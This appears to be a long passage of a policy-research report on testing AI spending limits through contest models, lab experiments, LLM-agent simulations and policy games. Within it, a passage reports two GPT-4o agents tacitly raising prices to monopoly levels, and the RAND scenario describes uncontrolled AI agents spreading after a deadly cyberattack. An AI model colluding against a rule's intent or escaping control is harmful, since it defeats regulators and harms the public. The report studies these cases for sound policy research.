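Suppose winning is worth 100 tokens to one company and 40 to another, and both know this. Neither can settle on a fixed amount. If the weaker company always spent 15, the stronger one would spend 16, and the weaker one would then do better to spend 17 or nothing at all. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The stronger company picks any amount from 0 to 40 with equal probability, while the weaker one stays out 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks from the same range. On average they spend 20 and 8 tokens.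 In general, if the prize is worth H to the stronger company and L to the weaker one, they spend an expected total of

L(H + L) ÷ 2H,

which is 28 tokens here. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), showed that a limit can push this total up. The table applies their result to the example.

| | No limit | Limit of 18 each | Limit of 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger company's average spending | 20 | 18 | 10 |
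| Weaker company's average spending | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 36 | 20 |
| Higher of the two amounts, on average | 22.7 | 18 | 10 |
| Weaker company's chance of winning | 20% | 50% | 50% |

With a limit of 18 tokens, the stronger company can no longer outspend a rival that spends the full amount. If both spend 18, a coin toss decides the winner, which gives the weaker company an even chance of a prize worth 40. Because that chance is worth 20 tokens, more than the 18 it spends, the weaker company always takes part. It spends 10 tokens more than before, while the stronger company spends only 2 fewer.

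At a limit of 10, both companies still spend the maximum, but the total falls. Limits between 14 and 20 raise total spending, and limits below 14 reduce it. Limits between 20 and 40 leave the average total at 28, because the companies raise some of their lower bids to the limit, which offsets the high bids they can no longer make. To predict a limit's effect, a regulator would have to know what winning is worth to the weaker company.

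The limit also makes the weaker company more likely to win. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), in which Che and Gale defended their paper, describes this as a less efficient allocation of the prize. For AI, this effect might be good or bad, depending on which company is more careful.

### When does the paradox disappear?

The highest spender in an AI race may still lose, because research involves luck. Economists often model this luck as a lottery contest, in which a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Hanming Fang showed in 2002 that a limit doesn't raise total spending in such a contest. With the same prizes of 100 and 40, the companies would spend about 20.4 and 8.2 tokens without a limit. With a limit of 18, the stronger company spends 18 and the weaker one 8.8, so the total falls from 28.6 to 26.8. A limit of 10 lowers the total to 20. An extra token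 in a lottery slightly improves a company's chance of winning but never guarantees it, so the limit gives the weaker company no sudden reason to spend much more.

The paradox can also disappear when companies don't know what winning is worth to their rivals. In *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela (2002) studied contests in which each competitor knows only its own value. They found that a limit never raises average effort, however many competitors there are, if each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a limit can raise average effort when there are enough competitors. In *Common-value All-pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps*, Einy, Haimanko and colleagues found that some limits also raise total effort when one of two rivals is better informed than the other.

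*Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) explains why these models give different results. In Che and Gale's contest, the weaker rival faces an opponent who nearly always spends something, while the stronger rival faces one who usually stays out. A small change in the limit can therefore bring the weaker rival in all at once. In a contest with many competitors, everyone faces nearly the same opposition, so a small change in the limit has only a small effect.

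Olszewski and Siegel also show why a regulator should distinguish money from computing power. In a large contest, a limit always reduces the total cost of competitors' effort, but it can increase the total effort if the cost of each extra unit rises steeply. Suppose AI companies compete for scarce chips, and the last few thousand chips cost far more than the first few thousand. A limit on computing power could then reduce what a large industry spends while increasing the computing power it uses.

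Frontier AI has features of several of these models. It has few serious competitors and they are unequal, as in Che and Gale's contest, but they keep many plans secret and luck affects their research. We can't tell from theory alone which features matter most.

The models above also assume that nobody can exceed the limit. A law usually punishes excess spending instead of making it impossible, and a rich company may choose to overspend and pay the penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, found that a limit rivals can exceed at a higher cost reduces spending in Che and Gale's original contest. Che and Gale responded that such a limit can still raise rivals' total costs if the same bid costs one rival more than another. Neither result helps much if the penalty is trivial. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, for instance, would hardly influence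 a decision to spend billions. In the experiments below, participants could not exceed the limit.

### What happened when volunteers faced a limit?

In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran the most direct test of Che and Gale's result. They recruited 240 people, mainly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn and paired them in contests for a prize worth 180 "Talers" to one player and 60 to the other. Each person played 40 rounds against changing opponents and swapped roles after 20. The computer chose four rounds for payment, at 60 Talers to the euro, and participants earned €17.58 on average, including the €15 they started with.

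The researchers compared a contest with no effective limit to contests with a strict limit of 29 Talers or a mild one of 53. With the mild limit, they also varied how ties were broken, since theory predicts that favouring the weaker player will raise total spending. The table shows average spending in rounds 11–20 and 31–40, when players had some experience of their role, with predictions in brackets.

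| Limit | Who wins a tie | Stronger player | Weaker player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in effect | Either, by coin toss | 33.3 (30.0) | 12.4 (10.0) | 45.7 (40.0) |
| 29 | Either, by coin toss | 25.2 (29.0) | 20.2 (29.0) | 45.4 (58.0) |
| 53 | Either, by coin toss | 35.2 (30.0) | 17.5 (10.0) | 52.8 (40.0) |
| 53 | Weaker player, five times in six | 25.7 (33.3) | 26.1 (47.0) | 51.9 (80.3) |
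| 53 | Weaker player, always | 27.0 (23.4) | 31.2 (45.2) | 58.2 (68.6) |

The strict limit encouraged weaker players to spend more, as Che and Gale's model predicts, but stronger players cut back by about as much. Total spending was almost the same as without a limit, instead of 45 percent higher as predicted. Favouring the weaker player in a tie had a similar result, because stronger players gave up more easily than they should have. No difference in total spending between the contests was statistically significant.

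Part of the shortfall under the strict limit was almost unavoidable. The theory predicts that both players will always spend exactly 29, so any mistake can only lower the total. Weaker players spent nothing 22 percent of the time. They earned 6.2 Talers on average when they spent 29 and between 0 and 3.0 when they spent nothing, so the mistake cost them only about 5 to 10 cents, and only if the computer picked that round for payment.

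The experiment doesn't rule out a sizeable effect either. Players met repeatedly within groups of eight, so each version of the contest provides only six independent observations. The researchers estimate a 71 percent probability that the mild limit changed total spending by no more than 10 Talers, which leaves a 29 percent probability of a larger change.

The conclusion also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2016), reported that a moderate limit could raise total spending by almost 30 percent. It focused on averages across all 40 rounds, in which players spent 59.1 Talers under the mild limit with a coin toss and 46.9 without a limit. In the later rounds, which the published version emphasises, the gap is about half as large. Anyone testing limits for AI should decide which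 rounds to analyse before seeing the data.

### Can a limit protect the leader?

Che and Gale's limit helps the weaker rival because the stronger one's only advantage is a greater willingness to spend. A company may instead have a head start, such as a better model or a more familiar name. Otsubo (2012), in *Contests with Incumbency Advantages*, examined an advantage of this type with 256 students in Jena. An "incumbent" and a "challenger" competed for the same prize, but the incumbent won every tie. The students played 60 rounds with a limit of 13 or 8 tokens. These are the averages for the last 30 rounds:

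| Prize | Limit | Incumbent's spending | Challenger's spending | Total | Incumbent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 71.2% |
| 15 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 86.8% |
| 20 | 13 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 81.2% |
| 20 | 8 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 89.1% |

The lower limit reduced spending and helped the incumbent win more often. An incumbent who spends the maximum is certain to win, because the challenger can only match it, and a lower limit reduces the amount the incumbent must spend to do this. Pastine and Pastine (2011) reached a similar conclusion in a model of election campaigns, where a ceiling can help the incumbent even if the incumbent is better at raising money. Their earlier paper, *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), finds that when a politician prefers one lobbyist's position, tightening an effective limit always reduces total contributions.

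In Otsubo's experiment, theory predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. Total spending should have equaled the limit, so lowering the limit from 13 to 8 should have reduced spending by 5 tokens. Spending fell by 2.6 tokens with the smaller prize and 3.5 with the larger one, mainly because challengers spent less than predicted under the higher limit. With a prize of 15 and a limit of 13, they should have stayed out 20 percent of the time but did so 38 percent.

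Earlier experiments by Amnon Rapoport and Wilfred Amaldoss also gave rivals a fixed spending limit, but nobody won if the two spent the same amount. Otsubo reports that average behaviour in these experiments was consistent with the theory. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Lugovskyy (2003) showed in a comment on this work, *Caps on Bidding in All-Pay Auctions*, that some of the contests had more than one stable outcome, including outcomes in which two players in identical positions behave differently. Rapoport and Amaldoss later replied that their data gave no support to these unequal outcomes.

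The dispute matters for policy because the same rule can produce different results with different players if a contest has several stable outcomes. In any case, these experiments treated the spending limit as part of the players' budget and did not test it as a policy. They show how people compete under a limit, but are weaker evidence of what introducing one would change.

### Why does overspending matter?

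Participants in contest experiments often spend more than theory predicts. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, describe this as a regular finding in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two players. Results are less consistent when there are only two players, and people can also spend too little, as Otsubo's challengers did. Possible explanations for overspending include mistakes, impulsiveness, a wish to earn more than the opponent, and the pleasure of winning.

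Overspending makes a limit look more effective than the theory implies. In the first example, a limit of 18 tokens per player should raise total spending from 28 to 36 tokens. But suppose that without a limit, people who enjoy winning spend a total of 42 tokens, 50 percent more than predicted. They can't overspend under the limit, because 36 is the most that two players can spend. The experiment would show the limit reducing spending by 14 percent, when the theory predicts a 29 percent increase.

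If a spending limit reduces overspending in an experiment, whether it would do the same at AI companies depends on why the participants overspent. If they were confused, the effect should shrink as they gain experience, and it may not appear at all in a company with professional advisers. If they wanted to win for its own sake, the effect may also appear in companies, because some executives may feel the same way. An experimenter could measure this desire by adding a few rounds in which the prize is worth nothing and seeing who still pays to win.

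### What would an AI spending limit cover?

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter about slowing automated AI development, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*. It gives several detailed ideas for slowing that development, none of which is a limit on spending. Its main proposal would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

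The group also describes a temporary pause, during which companies could use computing power only to serve customers. Under another option, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In a more ambitious version, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and that risk would have to stay below a ceiling.

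The group used its own forecasting model to graph how much these rules would slow progress. It started from two members' median estimates and assumed that companies would comply once AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. The graphs show what these assumptions imply, but they are not experimental evidence of how companies would react.

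A company's response will depend on what the limit covers, because it can put more effort into whatever the limit leaves out.

| What the limit covers | How a company could still speed up | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy cheaper chips as prices fall, or get a partner to pay | Accounts, including those of partners and affiliates |
| Total computing power | Hire more researchers, or find more efficient algorithms | How many chips the company controls and how heavily it uses them |
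| Share of computing power used for research | Buy more chips for every purpose | What the company uses each chip for |

Suppose a company's progress equals the square root of the product of its spending on computing power and its spending on research staff. If it spends 50 on each, it makes 50 units of progress. If a rule halves its computing budget to 25 and the company does nothing else, progress falls to 35.4. If it spends the savings on staff, total spending stays the same and progress falls only to 43.3, a drop of 13 percent. An experiment in which participants can buy only computing power could not show this shift in spending.

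A limit on the share of computing power used for research, like California's proposed cap on automated AI research, still lets a company do more research by increasing its total computing power. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, each extra unit of computing power for capabilities research would require 14 extra units for customers and 5 for published safety work. This makes expansion expensive, but less so for a company that already has many paying customers, so the rule could favour the market leader.

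AI Futures Project anticipates several loopholes. A company might let an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data, or it might train new models on its records of customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and place auditors inside the companies. Companies could still stockpile data before a pause, and during the pause their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

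American campaign finance offers some field evidence of substitution. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* found that state limits on contributions by political action committees, which collect and spend money on politics, increased the number of committees, although very strict limits reduced it. AI developers can't divide themselves so easily, but they could move work to partners or subsidiaries. An experiment could let participants move work in this way for a fee, and vary the chance that an inspector notices.

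### Which outcome should an experiment measure?

Economists who study contests usually measure total spending, often to learn how much effort a prize will attract. A regulator of frontier AI probably cares more about how fast the most advanced models improve. If that depends mainly on the company that spends the most, Che and Gale's paradox may not be a serious objection to a limit. In the first table, a limit of 18 raises total spending from 28 to 36 but reduces the higher of the two amounts from an average of 22.7 to 18, so the most advanced models would improve more slowly.

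The same limit also makes the companies equal. This could be dangerous, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, two hostile rivals who know they are close have the most reason to cut corners. If companies learn from each other's published research, higher total spending could also speed up the leader. An experiment should therefore record each company's progress, the gap between them, and their combined spending.

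An experiment on spending limits should also include a rival that the limit doesn't cover, such as a company in another country. If the limit of 18 applied only to the stronger company, the weaker one could guarantee victory by spending slightly more than 18, and would win about 96 percent of the time. AI Futures Project recognises the problem and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That forecast could change if Chinese companies had fewer American models and ideas to learn from.

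Players in the laboratory contests above could spend only on winning, so those contests leave out safety work, unlike the AI race game. A company with a budget of 100 might spend 80 on speed and 20 on safety. If a limit cuts its total budget to 70, the company could keep the same proportions and spend 14 on safety, or it could spend all 70 on speed to keep up with its rivals. Both choices cut total spending by 30 percent, but the second eliminates safety spending.

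Exempting safety work from the limit would remove one reason for companies to cut that work, but would also encourage them to relabel other research as safety. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the exempt work, so that a company that secretly did capabilities research under the safety heading would pay the whole cost and then have to share the results with competitors. The group admits that publication could also make the safety work less useful, because companies wouldn't want to test their most valuable code in public.

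A laboratory could test this idea directly. Participants would divide a budget between speed and safety, with a limit on speed alone, and some projects labelled "safety" would also make their product faster. In a randomly chosen half of the contests, the computer would mimic publication by giving the rival the same gain in speed. If participants chose fewer of the disguised projects in those contests without spending less on genuine safety, the publication requirement would be working as intended. If they cut both, the requirement would need exemptions, and auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

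## What can simulations, AI agents and policy games add?

Testing one version of a spending limit could take hundreds of paid participants, and legislators may have dozens of versions to choose from. Researchers can try many more versions on a computer, either by calculating how imaginary companies would respond or by telling large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to play the companies. They can also ask officials and experts to act out a scenario in a policy game. The results need different kinds of checking from those of an experiment, even though they may look similar.

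| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What would make a comparison of rules credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary or agent-based model | Payoffs, and a rule for how players learn | The share of players using each strategy | The same ranking under all plausible assumptions |
| LLM agents | A written role, the rules and the payoffs | The agents' choices, often with reasons | A match with human results that the LLM could not have seen in training |
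| Policy game | A scenario, a facilitator, and officials or experts | A story of what each team did, and notes of the discussion | Many groups, randomly assigned to different rules |

### When does the ranking of two rules flip?

In an evolutionary model, players gradually copy whichever strategies earn more, as the teams do in Han and colleagues' race model. An agent-based model follows each player separately, so the players can differ in size, wealth or what they know. Both kinds of model produce results that follow from the payoffs and the learning rule. These results may surprise the modeller, but they contain no information about AI companies beyond what the modeller put in.

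Changing a game's assumptions can change its conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games about the race to build AGI. When Root adds cumulative risks such as misuse, the players may have reason to cooperate.

A modeller can put this sensitivity to use by looking for the point at which one rule overtakes another. Take a game that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, borrowed from an evolutionary model by Alalawi and colleagues. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to be strict. With one of the sets of numbers that Buscemi and colleagues used, the payoffs are:

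- A user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.4 from an unsafe one.
- A developer earns 4 if a user adopts its product. Safety costs 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 if the regulator is strict.
- A regulator earns 4 when a user adopts AI, for instance through a tax on sales. Being strict has a cost, c. Punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, but the government may pay a bonus for catching one.

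Suppose a government is choosing between two policies. It could pay regulators a bonus of 10.5 for each unsafe developer they catch, while users adopt AI without knowing how strict the regulator is. Or it could pay no bonus but publish each regulator's record, so that users adopt AI only where the regulator is strict.

Under the bonus policy, a strict regulator gains 10 from each unsafe developer, after the cost of punishment. Being strict is therefore worthwhile only if the share of unsafe developers exceeds c/10. If every developer were safe, regulators would have nobody to punish and would become less strict, and some developers would then become unsafe again. As a result, the share of unsafe developers fluctuates around c/10.

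Under the public record, a lenient regulator earns nothing because users don't adopt AI. Regulators do better by being strict as long as c is below 4, and developers facing strict regulators prefer to be safe. When c is above 4, regulators stop being strict and users stop adopting AI.

| Cost of being strict (c) | Safe developers with the bonus | Average gain per user with the bonus | Safe developers with the public record | Average gain per user with the public record |
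|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 3.8 | 100% | 4 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.7 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.8 | 0% | 0 |

The ranking reverses when the cost of strictness exceeds 4, the regulator's payoff from adoption. The number 4 should not be taken literally, but the calculation shows that the cost of strict regulation matters most to this choice. A government could find out that cost before arguing about anything else in the model.

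The results also depend on how players learn. Suppose users begin by distrusting all AI, so nobody adopts it. Regulators then gain nothing by being strict, and developers gain nothing by being safe. Even if being strict lowers a regulator's payoff by only 0.5, publishing the record makes strictness worthwhile only when more than one user in seven responds to the record, and safety worthwhile only when more than one in three does. If players only copy those who earn more, they stay stuck, although all of them would be better off cooperating. They can escape if enough users occasionally experiment. The modeller has to decide how often players experiment, usually without any data on how AI companies or their customers learn.

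*Experimental wargames to address the complexity scarcity gap* (2020) describes a similar difficulty in research on nuclear conflict. The situations are too complicated to model from first principles, and there are too few historical cases to fill the gaps. As a result, models tend to be too simple or to reflect the analyst's own assumptions.

### What happened when LLMs played the game?

Buscemi and colleagues also had LLM agents (LLMs told to take on a role and make decisions) play the game. One agent was the user, one the developer and one the regulator. Each received a written description of the game and its payoffs, and the agents could not communicate with each other. All three agents in a game used the same LLM, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large.

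They set the cost of strict regulation at 0.5 or 5, varied the regulator's bonus, and made unsafe products either slightly harmful or slightly useful to users. Some games lasted one round and others ten. The table describes the most common behaviour.

| Version of the game | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| One round, regulator's record hidden, strictness expensive | Users mostly refuse to adopt AI | Users adopt, developers are safe, regulators are strict |
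| One round, regulator's record public | Users adopt, developers are safe, regulators are strict | Users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are lenient |
| Ten rounds, regulator's record hidden | Developers and regulators start out cooperative and become less so | Cooperation falls at first and then recovers |

Publishing the regulator's record made GPT-4o agents more cooperative and Mistral agents much less cooperative. A researcher who tested only one of these LLMs could have given a government opposite advice depending on which one they chose.

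When strictness reduced payoffs only slightly, Mistral's three agents earned nothing, although they would have earned 4, 3.5 and 3.5 by cooperating. This doesn't show that Mistral misread the payoffs, because the game has the same trap as the evolutionary model, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who understood the game but expected the others not to cooperate could have made the same choices, and so could one that reacted to the wording.

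Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the LLMs combine the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data, such as public distrust of AI, but leave this for others to test. They also ran the study to see how LLMs might behave if organisations used them to help draft rules. Whether the agents resemble people doesn't matter for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for predicting how companies will respond to a rule.

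### Do LLMs reproduce the results of human experiments?

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the hope that using LLMs as participants, or "silicon samples", could relieve behavioural science of high costs and small samples. With LLM participants, a researcher could try 500 versions of a reporting deadline in an afternoon.

The most ambitious attempt so far is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion adjustable parameters, on the results of psychology experiments. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), the training data contained 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur matched human behaviour better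 than both the original Llama and existing psychological models, including on some tasks outside its training data.

That last result is the most relevant to new rules, because an LLM has no experiments on them to learn from. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* trained 14 smaller LLMs on the same data and found that size did not limit how well they predicted experiments like those in the training set, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones. A small model could therefore pass every test on familiar experiments and still predict badly when a researcher introduces a rule nobody has tried.

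Critics of Centaur mostly dispute what its predictive success means. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it is on a path towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar theoretical concerns while acknowledging that Centaur predicts well. Good predictions might satisfy a regulator, but they don't explain why a rule works, so they can't answer Plott's question of whether it works for the reasons its designers had in mind.

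LLMs without this special training have also reproduced some human results. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested them in laboratory markets. In a market with positive feedback, prices rise when traders expect them to, as with shares. With negative feedback, an expected rise leads producers to supply more, which brings the price down. People follow price trends differently in these two markets, and the LLM agents showed the same difference. But the agents were less naive than people and more stubborn in markets with negative feedback.

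Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues titled *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds that LLMs broadly follow human tendencies but are more cooperative and altruistic than the median person. Their answers also vary less, usually forming one cluster where human answers often form several. This is a serious weakness for research on AI safety, where a single reckless company may matter more than how companies behave on average. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) likewise calls it unclear whether LLMs can capture the inconsistency of human decisions.

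*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes the most worrying result for comparing rules. GPT-4o played three standard economic games, each with six sets of payoffs, over 50 sessions. The researchers used a standard formula to estimate its "guilt", or β, which is how much satisfaction a player loses for each point they are ahead of the other player. Giving away one point lowers the player's own score by 1 and their lead by 2, so it raises their satisfaction if β is above 0.5. The estimate for GPT-4o was 0.67, compared with a human benchmark of 0.24. By this formula, GPT-4o would share until both players were equal, while the benchmark human would keep the points.

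GPT-4o's choices also hardly changed when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues call such assistants "nice but naïve". Their insensitivity to payoffs nearly rules them out for testing fines or deadlines, which are meant to work by changing payoffs. A researcher who quadrupled the fine for hiding an accident might see no change in behavior and wrongly conclude that fines are useless.

Telling GPT-4o to be selfish did not solve the problem, but training it on a few hundred examples did. The researchers had generated those examples from a mathematical formula for how a selfish or moral player should act. An LLM trained this way is therefore a more expensive version of the formal model, and its results follow from the formula much as the formal model's do.

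An LLM used to compare rules should be judged more on whether it reproduces the change a rule causes in people's choices than on how often it makes the same choice as a person. Suppose a disclosure rule raises the share of people who pay for a safety test from 50 to 70 percent. With one LLM, the share rises from 75 to 95 percent, and with another it stays at 60 percent. The second LLM is closer to people both with and without the rule, but only the first reproduces the 20-point increase.

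### Wording, memory and false precision

An LLM's answer can depend on details that a person would barely notice. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one of the three agents a short personality, such as "risk-averse" or "strict", most of the cooperation that GPT-4o had shown with a public record disappeared. They tried this in only one version of the game. People are sensitive to wording too. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2026), Gai and colleagues registered a plan to test whether the same wording affects people and LLMs in the same way. In one part of the plan, 200 people would play standard games, either choosing a number freely or picking from a list of 21 options, and the researchers would compare the effect on people with the effect on LLMs.

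Another problem is that LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text, including published experiments, so an LLM that gives the typical human answer in a famous game may be repeating what it has read. Buscemi and colleagues see their unusual game as an advantage because the LLMs are unlikely to have encountered results from it, but this also left them with no human results for comparison. A researcher could avoid both problems by recording an LLM's predictions for a new experiment, running the experiment with people, and then checking the predictions. The AI race experiment would have made a good test before its results came out, because an LLM would have had to predict that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would make almost no difference.

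Large numbers of runs can make weak evidence look strong. If an LLM agent reports an accident in 600 of 1,000 runs, the usual margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, but that margin applies only to one LLM with one prompt. If ten different LLMs had reporting rates that typically varied by 20 points around their average, the margin for that average would be about 14 points, however many times the researcher ran each one. Neither margin accounts for differences between LLMs and people.

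Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *NomicLaw*, ran a simulation in which LLMs proposed rules for AI, argued for them and voted. Groups of five copies of one LLM produced 1,000 observations, but Hota and Jokinen ran no significance tests on these because the copies were not independent. They ran the tests only on groups of ten different LLMs.

The make-up of the group seemed to affect behaviour. When grouped together, copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87 percent of the time. In mixed groups, the rates for all ten LLMs ranged from 3 to 44 percent. Hota and Jokinen attribute the difference to diversity, but group size may explain some of it, since an agent voting at random would choose its own proposal 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 10 percent in a group of ten.

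An article in War on the Rocks makes the fair point that AI players should be compared with human players, not with perfection. People have quirks too, but a researcher can average out some of them by recruiting different people for each game. Running the same LLM again doesn't average out its quirks in this way.

### What can policy games reveal?

Players in a policy game may know a great deal about AI companies or governments. *Intelligence Rising* is one of the best-documented games about AI. Two of its four teams represent the American and Chinese governments, and the other two represent technology companies. The teams try to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep some of these choices secret.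 A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In the games, companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. When teams agreed to slow down, somebody usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

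That record is striking, but it partly reflects the game's design. The creators deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and they set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Governments were usually too slow. The players did choose not to act, so the result is still informative, but the game made inaction dangerous from the start. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing earlier in the game often prevented catastrophe. The facilitators and their dice determined how dangerous the AI was, so this finding also partly reflects the game's rules.

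The three facilitators also helped create the game and write the paper. Written records existed for only 17 of the 43 games, and the facilitators relied partly on memory for the rest. They acknowledge these limitations, and the game's main purpose was teaching. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier account by some of the same people, lists education and finding gaps in research among the uses of such role-play.

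RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises in which participants advise the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a cyberattack killing 26 people in Los Angeles. After discussing how to respond, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

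The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but to cooperate with China quickly if the cause was a rogue AI. They therefore asked for better ways to trace an attack to its source. This suggests that a reporting rule could, for example, require developers to send records that would help investigators identify the developers' AI agents. The exercise does not show how many developers would comply.

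*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Another gap was that the officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks. They had to depend on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. A rival then released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost much of its influence.

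Confidential reports may help a regulator only if it can check them independently. An experiment with paid inspections could test this. It would be like the one for published safety summaries, but with a regulator instead of the bystander.

### Why do most policy games lack random assignment?

RAND's exercises were meant to identify problems and useful preparations, so it made sense to improve the scenario along the way. Smith and colleagues made small changes between the four runs. The participants also differed, with current or former government officials making up all 11 participants in one run but only one of 12 in another. Because of these differences, the runs could not have given a fair comparison of two rules.

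Senior officials are hard to recruit, and each group provides only one independent result because its members influence one another. The 50 participants in the four RAND runs therefore provide only four observations. More sessions would help, and Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. But even the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games would be too few to reliably detect a 20-point difference between two rules. If the games had been split randomly between the rules, and 50 percent had succeeded under one and 70 percent under the other, the margin of error around that difference would be about 29 points.

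Experimental wargames try to solve these problems by simplifying the game and running it many times. The Project on Nuclear Gaming, a group of American researchers, built a game called SIGNAL in which players lead imaginary countries with nuclear weapons. Fixed rules determine the result of each move, while a control team decides in the group's more traditional tabletop version. This matters because a facilitator who expects a policy to work might judge it more kindly. The researchers can change one thing, such as whether a country has low-yield nuclear weapons, and compare how players behave in each case.

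Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a game with 580 players to study how cyber technology affects the risk of nuclear war. They call it "quasi-experimental", meaning that it compares conditions without meeting every requirement of a full experiment. Even with this many players, results are fairly uncertain when people decide in groups. If 580 people played in teams of five, there would be 116 teams. With half of the teams under each rule and the same 50 and 70 percent success rates, the margin of error would be about 17 points, just small enough to detect the 20-point difference.

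A similar game could compare rules for AI. Teams would run companies, and a computer would randomly assign some to a disclosure rule and others to a reporting rule. It would also use fixed probabilities to decide whether an unsafe product causes an accident and whether anyone discovers a false report. This game would be less realistic than *Intelligence Rising*, where players can invent a joint venture or bribe an engineer, because its fixed rules would allow only the actions its designers had thought of.

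### Choosing a method for the job

That freedom makes open-ended policy games good at finding loopholes. A lawyer playing an AI company could move a dangerous test to a subsidiary that the rule doesn't cover, and one game would be enough to reveal the problem. LLM agents can also help, even if they are poor substitutes for people. A researcher could ask them for hundreds of ways around a draft law, and a lawyer could then check whether each one works, losing only a few minutes on each bad suggestion.

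LLM agents have already shown how a rule could fail in this way. In a pricing simulation described by Chen and colleagues, two GPT-4o agents told not to undermine profits gradually raised their prices to the level a monopolist would charge, and sometimes higher. They never communicated, so a ban on companies agreeing prices might not have caught them. The simulation can show legislators this gap, but not how often real companies would set prices this way.

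All these methods can generate hypotheses. Policy games are better for suggesting factors nobody had thought to include, such as the officials' dependence on the developer's account, while formal models are better for working out when an effect should appear or reverse. Agreement between a game and a model is weak confirmation if the same researchers' beliefs about AI races shaped both.

To estimate how much a rule changes human behaviour, researchers still need to assign people to it at random, in a laboratory experiment or an experimental wargame. The cheaper methods can help them decide which conditions to test. In the game of users, developers and regulators, for example, the public record should work better than the bonus when strictness costs 3 and worse when it costs 5. Volunteers could play both versions under both policies. If the ranking didn't reverse, the researchers would know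 that the model was missing something important about how people respond.

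## Do the participants and the stakes resemble those at an AI company?

Executives at a frontier AI company usually decide together, know their industry well and may stand to gain or lose fortunes. Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers who decided alone for a few pounds or dollars. A sceptical official could reasonably ask why their choices should influence a law. An experiment can misestimate how careful executives are and still correctly identify which rule makes them more careful, so its value depends on which of these the official wants to know.

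### Average behaviour and response to a rule

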